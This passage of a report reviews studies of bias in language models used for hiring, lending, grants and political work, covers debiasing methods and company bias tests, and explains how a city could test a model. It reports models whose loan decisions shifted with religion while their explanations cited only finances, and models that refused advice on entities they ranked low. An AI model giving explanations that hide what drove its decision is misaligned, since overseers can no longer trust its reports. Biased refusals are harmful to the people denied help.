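Nationality had larger and more varied effects in a simulation of allocating scarce academic resources. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models to decide who should get resources such as paywalled articles and unpublished datasets. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries. When both applicants came from countries with equal incomes, these models had a weak preference or none for the applicant from the Global South, so they seem to have responded mainly to economic need. The smaller Gemma and Llama models favoured applicants from the Global North regardless of their countries' incomes.

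Whether the first pattern is an error depends on the owner's policy. A charity that sends articles to researchers who can't afford them would probably welcome it, but an archive that promised to treat every request equally would not. The archive might never notice the pattern, because each refusal would look reasonable by itself. The contrast between the two groups of models also shows that switching suppliers can reverse a bias.

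The evidence that models show nationality bias in immigration decisions is mixed. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT models choose between applicants who differed in education, skills, country of origin and other attributes. Most countries had no statistically significant effect, and origin was among the least influential attributes. But the study also found that the models made some clear judgements based on origin and tended to favour more privileged groups. The models included GPT-3.5, so these results may not apply to current systems.

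Country names also affected legal analysis. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) described imaginary attacks by one country on another, then swapped the countries and kept every other fact the same. They asked seven open-weight models, with no assigned role, to classify each attack under international law, rate its severity and defend each side. Another LLM scored how unequally each model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15.

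Every model treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, less equally than control pairs, such as France and Germany or two fictional countries. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. For some models, much of the difference came from refusing to answer, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The score counts unequal treatment in either direction, so it doesn't show that a model consistently supports one side. Unequal treatment would be a problem for a ministry that uses a model to flag possible war crimes, whether or not it consistently favored one side.

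Evidence on party membership is much weaker. NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports that a political affiliation on a résumé led some models to sort the résumé incorrectly. Claude made this mistake most often, followed by GPT-3.5, while Google's Bard showed no bias. All three systems are obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

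More recent evidence concerns parties rather than their members. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found a systematic negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties, which persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. A parliamentary office should take this bias into account if it has a model sort motions with the party's name attached. The finding doesn't show that the same model would reject a job applicant who once volunteered for one of those parties.

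### A preference for text written by LLMs

Models can also favor their own writing, a preference unrelated to politics or demographic groups. Many applicants now use an LLM to write their résumés, and employers may use one to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people, even after controlling for content quality. This preference was stronger in larger models.

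*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that models preferred the version of an application they had written themselves 67–82% of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist. At a 10% pass rate, this equals a bias of about 0.12 to 0.29 standard deviations, more than the largest advantage for Black applicants consistent with Vohra and Ravikiran's rating data.

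This preference fits the argument about systematic bias because it pushes many decisions the same way and has no obvious connection to the applicant's ability to do the job. A candidate who has a chatbot polish their résumé has shown little writing skill, so it is hard for the employer to defend the preference as a way to select for skill. Unlike racial bias, this preference can also be exploited by applicants who switch to the employer's model. If everyone switched, nobody would gain an advantage, but until then people who write their own applications would lose out.

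### Classification and policy work

A model may also decide how to label a text. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to label news articles as left, centre or right, without giving them a political role. They compared errors that placed an article too far right with those that placed it too far left. In the table, +1 means all the errors counted were to the right, −1 means all were to the left, and asterisks mark significant results.

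| Topic of the articles | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | +0.48* | +0.15* | +0.20* | +0.23* |
| Race | −0.09 | −0.61* | −0.49* | −0.52* |
| Immigration | +0.23* | −0.12* | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| LGBT issues | +0.27* | −0.21* | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Abortion | +0.20 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

All four models placed election news too far to the right, while three placed articles about race too far to the left. None leaned significantly either way on abortion. A news site that uses the models' labels to balance its front page could overcorrect in opposite directions on different topics, and an overall score would hide both errors.

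The scores are poor evidence of the models' own politics. Someone on the left may see a centrist article as right-wing, so a left-leaning reader could make rightward errors. The calculation also counts a right-wing article labelled "centre" as a leftward error but ignores a left-wing article labelled "centre". Gemini mislabelled articles as "centre" more often than the other models did, which would make its errors look more leftward than they were.

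AI agents that do web research on their own also choose sources for the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, with and without a stored note about the user's politics. When the note identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources in the answer leaned further right. On average, the shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers, though it was significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A note identifying the user as a Democrat had no significant effect compared with no note. The researchers suggest this is because the sources already leaned left and had less room to shift further. Notes about the user's occupation had no significant effect.

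In legislative work, a model's lack of knowledge may cause more problems than its ideology. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification for each. An LLM judge compared the answers with the real documents on a five-point scale. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged more than 4.6, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. The models did well on routine laws, such as those that implement EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for more unusual proposals.

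Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of the local context is a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological bias. Their results support the concern about ignorance, but they didn't measure whether the invented reasons leaned left or right. They also asked for the legislators' reasons, which a model can supply without taking a position. The model's own leaning can influence its answer more when an official asks whether a proposal is good.

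### When the model plays a political role

Studies that assign a model a political role test how it plays that role rather than what it prefers. If a model votes badly when told to act as a conservative, it may be bad at imitating conservatives, whatever its own preferences are. Its preferences can still affect the results, though. In one of Arcuschin's tests, telling a model to answer as a Republican shifted its agreement with political statements 1.6 to 3 times as much as telling it to answer as a Democrat. The researchers think this is because its default answers were already closer to a Democrat's.

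*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) had models play individual Swiss lawmakers and compared the models' ratings with ratings based on the lawmakers' real speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for Social Democrats, 0.54 for Greens and 0.43 for the Liberals, but 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The researchers note that left-wing speakers may state more explicitly what they want done, which would make them easier to imitate.

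*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models predicted the votes of far-right groups in the European Parliament more accurately than those of far-left groups. A party that uses a model to forecast its rivals' votes should therefore check the model's accuracy for each rival, since an overall score for left-leaning bias wouldn't show which rivals' votes the model predicts poorly.

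Zhang and colleagues told their four models to act as delegates to the United Nations General Assembly and vote on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Gemini's votes matched those of 180 of the 200 delegations better than they matched those of the United States, while the other three models agreed slightly with the US. Many of these votes date from the Cold War, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would advise a foreign ministry today.

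In content moderation, Debevc and colleagues found that the model's size and the group a post targeted affected hate-speech verdicts more than the political role the model was given. The models judged a post's sentiment towards a topic most accurately when they had no role or a centrist one. A platform can avoid the errors that come from a partisan role by not assigning one, but the differences between target groups remain.

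### Whether detailed criteria leave room for preferences

Clear criteria can reduce the effect of a model's bias by leaving the model less to decide. In the worked example, the bias changes the result only for the 4% of group A whose unbiased scores lie just below the cutoff. If fixed rules supplied four-fifths of the score and the bias shrank in proportion, to 0.04 standard deviations, group A's pass rate would be about 10.7% instead of 14%.

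But adding criteria to a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use only those criteria. Arcuschin and colleagues used loan files with detailed financial information, and one sentence about religion still affected some decisions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when judging Japanese-style résumés in Japanese. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. The researchers consider it insufficient to tell models to be fair.

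Other details in a résumé can reveal the same information as a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed the names from Singaporean résumés but varied the languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest different ethnicities and genders. These details affected the outcomes even though they were irrelevant to the applicants' qualifications. Asking the models to explain their decisions may have increased the bias. Arcuschin, by contrast, found effects of about 3–5 points in hiring, compared with 6–12 points in an earlier study of the same résumés, and attributed the smaller effects to step-by-step reasoning.

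That earlier study, Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), also shows that applying criteria can require judgement. One of its instructions tells the model to check whether a requirement the applicant doesn't meet is truly necessary or an arbitrary filter that might exclude people because of race, gender or political orientation. This gives the model more discretion, though a careful recruiter might welcome the instruction. Criteria reduce the influence of preferences most when a program can check them, as it can check whether an applicant holds a valid licence.

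### The comparison with human deciders

People are biased too, so replacing a biased model with a human may expose applicants to more bias. Gao and colleagues based their experiment on one by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with White names than for those with Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo had a larger gap than these employers, but most later models had a smaller gap, which either favoured Black applicants or was not statistically significant.

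Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare when callback rates differ. In a 2004 experiment, a 3.2-point gap meant that white names got 50% more callbacks, because only about 6.5% of applications with Black names got one. If a model invited 56% of applicants, the same gap would mean about 6% more invitations. An employer would have to compare a model with its own recruiters, on the same applications and with the same number of places, to find out whether the model would be fairer.

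Models can also have preferences that differ from those of the people they replace. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) found that models strongly favoured college applicants who were the first in their family to attend or who qualified for a fee waiver. Real admissions often disadvantage these groups. Some colleges would see the models' preference as an improvement, but it would still change their admissions policy without anyone voting for it.

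When companies share a model, their decisions also lose some of the variety found among human deciders. An applicant who faces a prejudiced recruiter at one company can try another, but that helps less when both use the same system. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims, so far unproven, that this software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

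The same problem arises with errors that favour no group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing the name on a résumé could make its score unstable without consistently helping or hurting one group. The usual tests for discrimination compare group averages, so they miss this. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of an interview with each of 20 employers who decide independently. The chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 use the same model with similar prompts, and it marks down that résumé, they could all reject the applicant because of the same error.

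## Reducing the bias and testing a model before use

Developers can reduce a model's biases by training it further, and some publish tests of its political balance. Employers and agencies can't tell from those tests whether the model will favour some people in their files over others, so they have to test it on the task they will use it for.

### Training on a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by training it to choose between outcomes as a simulated citizens' assembly would, a method they call *utility control*. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and recommend a policy.

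The researchers wrote 12,746 questions, each a choice between two of 373 outcomes. For every question, they drew six profiles of US residents from census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and randomly assigned each person to be a Democrat or a Republican. Llama 3.3 70B played all six people and cast their votes. If four chose option A, the assembly's preference for A was 4/6, or about 67%.

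The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they continued its training on these questions. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible, and their loss had two parts. The main part compares the model's probability of answering "A", written q, with the assembly's share of votes for A. When that share is 2/3, it is:

loss = −(2/3) ln q − (1/3) ln(1 − q)

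This part of the loss is 0.64 when q is 67%, 0.69 when q is 50% and 1.54 when q is 99%. Training therefore penalises the model for being much more confident than the assembly, even when it picks the majority's side. The other part of the loss is the squared difference between the trained model's and the original model's activations on ordinary text. It discourages changes that would damage the model's other abilities.

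The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 questions that the researchers kept out of training. Its political bias also fell visibly on their map of policies and politicians. However, each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average, so the model had almost certainly seen nearly every test outcome during training, in other pairings. The test shows that the model learned the assembly's ranking of those outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would rank new ones.

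Training's effect on answers to open questions is also uncertain. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of its open answers before training and in 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues consider the link between the model's utilities and its open answers mostly preserved, but the link is so weak that an office has little reason to expect that changing the model's forced choices will change its recommendations.

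Six people simulated by an LLM do not reliably represent the public, partly because of chance. If 60% of the simulated population prefers A, six random voters will produce a majority for A only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority for B 18% of the time. But the model learns from about 10,000 questions, so many of these errors cancel out.

Errors in how Llama plays people don't cancel out. If it exaggerates what a Republican farmer thinks about immigration, it does so every time the census data supply a Republican farmer. The instructions also affected the votes by telling Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This may correct for a left-wing lean in Llama, but the researchers' wording could also push the target to the right. The simulated citizens also voted without hearing evidence or talking to each other, and evidence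 and discussion are the main reasons to value an assembly's recommendation over a poll. Real people could replace them, but the same design would need about 76,000 votes.

### Rewarding balance and help together

Phan and colleagues introduced *Political Consistency Training* in May 2026 to change how a model writes about politics. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. The model wrote answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them, and the training made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored well.

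The researchers took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote 1,000 training prompts. Half of these ask the model to tell the user about a topic. For each one, Gemini wrote two comparison answers that looked neutral, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. As the judge, Gemini then placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between the two and rated how much substance it had. The reward is the product of the two ratings:

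| Framing of the answer | Unusable | Sits on the fence | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slight slant | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The other 500 prompts are questions about how good or bad a particular policy, position or person is. The judge scores responses to these only on helpfulness, with rewards from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

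With either reward alone, the model could easily score well without being both balanced and helpful. If training rewarded only balance, the model could hedge on every topic or decline them all, giving the left and the right equally useless answers. The model could also write whatever case the user asked for and still criticize one party more harshly than the other if training rewarded only helpfulness.

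Instructions that make a model more balanced can also make it less helpful. Anthropic gives Claude written instructions on political even-handedness in its own chat service. When Phan and colleagues added them to the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, the model's score for balanced framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

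Political Consistency Training raised Qwen's score for balanced framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 judged these results, so the gains do not just reflect the model learning to satisfy the judge used in training. Three other judges gave the trained model between 45.2% and 59.8% for framing, compared with 17.4% to 23.1% for the original. One of the test's five wordings also appeared in training, but framing scores improved on the other four as well. On Anthropic's public test, which uses different prompts, the model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

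The training also brought Qwen's exchange rates between lives closer to equality, although none of the training prompts asked it to trade lives. Phan and colleagues report the average distance from equality on a logarithmic scale. The table converts this distance into a typical ratio, where 1 means the lives are valued equally.

| Category | Compared with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
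| Race | White people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | "You" | 35 | 15 |

This is the best evidence that the training changed more than Qwen's writing style. But a ratio of 3.3 is far from equal treatment, and some of the change may come from greater sensitivity to numbers rather than weaker preferences between groups. The original Qwen also valued every non-white group less than white people, the opposite of the pattern in several larger models. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well on a bias in the other direction.

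Another weakness is that the midpoint between left and right may not be neutral. If Gemini's left-wing comparison answers are more extreme than its right-wing ones, an answer halfway between them will lean left, and the model will be trained to treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked Gemini's pairs and found that 97.6% differed enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. However, the two answers in a usable pair could still be at unequal distances from the centre.

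Neither training method has a published test on real decisions, such as which loan applications to approve. Mazeika and colleagues measured choices between outcomes, and Phan and colleagues measured essays, forced choices and willingness to help. The political training also covered only single exchanges on American and other Western topics. A lender could adopt a model trained either way and find that a sentence about religion still changes its approvals, because the training never rewarded the model for ignoring that sentence.

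### How companies measure political balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
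- giving political opinions as its own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its older models. The answers stayed close to neutral on mild questions and were moderately biased on charged ones, with the largest effect on charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, nearly 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

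Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed in November. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

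Anthropic's pairs can reveal bias that would not show in a single answer. OpenAI's questions test whether a model goes along with an angry user. Neither test covers decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. OpenAI also left out answers that depend on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

Both companies used their own model to grade their products. Anthropic checked whether this biased the grades by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The models' agreement doesn't rule out bias, however, because they could share the same one.

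The comparison between companies is less reliable because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their standing instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. When Phan and colleagues ran the same test in 2026, Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. The gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 may come from the model, the setup or both, so a buyer can't assume that one version's score applies to the next.

Ordinary users can check a model for bias without an LLM judge. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in LLMs' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted the resulting answers. However, users may see a slant in an accurate answer because they dislike it.

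Anthropic notes that organisations building their own systems through Claude's programming interface needn't follow the company's standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values. The version in a council's grant software may therefore have different instructions from the version that scored 95%.

### A test for one particular use

Suppose a city wants a model to shortlist applications for small-business grants. It can test the model on its own task before relying on it:

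1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as reaching the shortlist, and decide how large a gap would be unacceptable.
2. Take real past applications. Keep the prompt, model version, reasoning setting and cutoff that the city plans to use.
3. Make two copies of each application that differ in one cue, such as the owner's country of birth. In a third copy, change something trivial, such as a hobby.
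4. If the model compares applications with each other, run every comparison in both orders.
5. Run each version several times.
6. Compare the share of each version that reaches the shortlist.

Real applications vary in quality, so a model is less likely to recognise a fairness test that uses them than one that uses identical invented profiles. Testing a copy of each application with a different hobby shows how often any edit changes the decision. If a new hobby changes 6% of decisions and a new country of birth also changes 6%, the country may have no more effect than any other edit, unless the changes it causes are mostly in the same direction.

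The city should compare shortlisting rates as well as average scores. It could also test extra applications near the cutoff, where a bias is most likely to change the outcome, but it would then have to give those applications less weight when estimating the effect on the whole pool, or the estimate would be too high.

Each cue needs its own comparison, which increases the risk of false alarms. If the city tests ten unrelated cues at the usual 5% level and the model has no bias, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The city can use a stricter level for each cue, or retest any cue that gives a positive result on new files.

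### How many cases the test needs

The earlier cutoff example had pass rates of 10% and 14%. To detect that gap reliably, a tester needs about 1,030 independent cases in each group. The formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a fair model would fail the test 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time. With pass rates of 0.10 and 0.14, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1204 = 0.2104, so n = 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,030.

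The same bias in the scores takes more cases to detect when few applicants pass:

| Pass rate without the bias | Pass rate with the bias | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 620 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1,030 |
| 1% | 1.67% | 4,600 |

Smaller gaps are much more expensive. Detecting 10% against 12% takes about 3,800 cases per group, and 10% against 11% takes about 14,700.

"Independent" means that each case is a different application. If the city runs 103 applications ten times each, it has 1,030 answers but only 103 applications, and these may be unusual. Repeated runs help measure how much the model's answers vary on one application, but they can't replace more applications.

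Matched copies can considerably reduce the number of applications needed, because the tester compares each application with itself. Suppose the cue changes 5% of all applications from rejected to accepted and 1% from accepted to rejected. The gap is still 4 percentage points, but the city needs only about 290 applications, each in two versions. If the model is so erratic that 12% change one way and 8% the other, the city needs about 980, so matching reduces the number very little.

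A model can be unfair even if a test finds no significant gap. If 10% of both groups pass in a test with 1,030 independent cases each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2.6 to +2.6 points. The true rates could still be 10% and 12%. The city should report the interval and compare it with the limit it set at the start.

### Why a general audit isn't enough

Preferences depend on the deployment context, so even a careful audit with general questions could mislead the city. Trhlik and colleagues found that the error can also be systematic. All five of their models ranked the Global North higher when comparing countries with no task than they did on average across the five contexts, and all five shifted towards the Global South when writing a video script. The gap between the two groups moved by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15 countries on matters of taste, such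 as which country has cooler people, but by only 0.4 on factual traits.

A general audit has no cutoff, so the auditor doesn't know the pass rate and can't say how many people a bias affects. The auditor also can't know what the city, in its prompt, tells the model to consider, or how much information a typical application contains.

General audits are still useful for choosing which models to try and which cues to test. If several audits find that a model favours applicants from poorer countries, the city should include country of birth in its own test. But it should not drop a cue just because a general audit found no bias from it.

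The city needs to repeat the test when it changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model. A newer version isn't always more balanced. On the covert-bias test by Phan and colleagues, the average of the two scores was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. The city should also retest after trying to fix a bias, because an instruction to ignore country of birth, for example, might do nothing or might make the model reject more applications from everyone.

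### US procurement rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending, issued guidance on 11 December, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under this guidance, LLMs must put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

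A developer that didn't mean its model to lean left or right hasn't "intentionally" built in a judgment, even if the model leans in every test. The neutrality requirement is broader, but applying it means measuring neutrality, and the companies' own measures count different things.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to its own procurement in May, stating that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy LLMs. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem because a vendor can choose the test on which its model looks most neutral.

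The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a contract clause in 2026 based on the principles. The 6 March draft banned "partisan or ideological judgments" and let the government test models and suspend those that failed. A supplier that broke the rules could lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system, as Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) explains. The June draft still required suppliers to develop and monitor LLMs in line with the principles, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

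The final version, issued on 28 September and effective 19 October 2026, is much weaker on this point. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it replaces the principles with a duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause applies only when an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause will operate as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

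The clause no longer lists the principles, but the executive order still binds agencies, and suppliers must provide documents about the principles on request. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An administration could use such a vague term to reject a model whose accurate answers it dislikes.

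Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) reports that OMB has called compliance material to contract eligibility and payment, so a company that breaks the rules could face triple damages for false claims. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that a contractor may be responsible for meeting the clause even when another company controls the underlying model, and that the clause covers the delivery of AI models, not their use. A model could therefore satisfy the clause and still give bad answers to an official who asks whether a grant relates "at all to DEI" without defining the term.

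### EU rules on high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by how they are used. High-risk uses include filtering job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping authorities examine asylum claims. Expressing a political opinion doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The act doesn't set a maximum gap in acceptance rates between groups.

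These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Under amendments that entered into force on 27 July, they will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In late 2026, an applicant who suspects that a model is biased must therefore rely on existing discrimination and data protection law. A bank that waits until the new deadline to test its model would take a legal risk, because discrimination is already illegal.

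### Rival standards of neutrality

A developer that wants to remove political bias has to decide what counts as neutral, although a tester can measure a gap without deciding this. Suppose a city official asks a model whether the council should cap rent increases. In a survey, 65% of residents said they want a cap, but most of the economists the city consulted expect it to reduce the number of homes for rent.

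Under a standard of refusal, the model declines to recommend anything. The best argument for this is that a model that takes a side could push thousands of councils the same way, and voters can't remove it from office. But refusal leaves the official without help. Refusals can also be biased. Slama and colleagues found that models declined more often to advise on entities they ranked low. OpenAI counts a refusal without good reason as a fault.

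Under equal treatment, the model gives the official equally strong cases for and against the cap. Anthropic's test and Political Consistency Training both aim for equal treatment. It is attractive because people who disagree about the cap can still agree on it, and a tester can check it by swapping the sides. It works less well when the evidence strongly favors one side. Phan and colleagues' own list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, which presents a fringe view as equal to a consensus.

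A model that matches public opinion would recommend the cap. Defenders of this approach can argue that public decisions bind everyone, so they should be guided by residents' views rather than those of a developer in another city. Utility control follows this idea, though with simulated citizens. But a majority may want something unfair to a minority, and residents might change their minds after hearing the evidence. Phan and colleagues suggest a representative assembly as a target partly for these reasons, and partly because the midpoint between left and right on an issue isn't necessarily what people would agree on.

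A model that follows expert evidence would warn against the cap if the council wants more rented housing. Voters' hopes don't change a policy's effects, and bad forecasts hurt the people who act on them. But while economists can estimate how many homes the city would lose, their training doesn't teach them how to weigh those homes against the security of people who already rent. Accuracy may also conflict with political balance. Phan and colleagues cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training models to be truthful made them lean left. If that holds for current models, following one of OMB's two principles could make it harder to follow the other.

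The remaining option is for the model to state the values behind its advice. It might recommend a cap if the council puts current tenants first, and advise against one if the council cares more about people looking for a home. This leaves the choice with the official and fits OMB's exception for judgments the user can readily see. But it depends on the model describing its reasons correctly, and Arcuschin and colleagues found that religion could affect loan decisions that a model explained in purely financial terms.

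For the rent cap, the council could ask for the evidence, the survey and a strong case on each side, then vote. It can't do that for 5,000 grant applications if the software needs a yes or no for each. A model that refuses to answer or argues both sides doesn't produce a decision, so someone has to choose the values in advance and write them into the criteria. If the council decides to give extra points to businesses in poor districts, a higher pass rate there is an intended result. The council can use the matched copies to check whether the model follows a rule that the owner's country of birth should make no difference.
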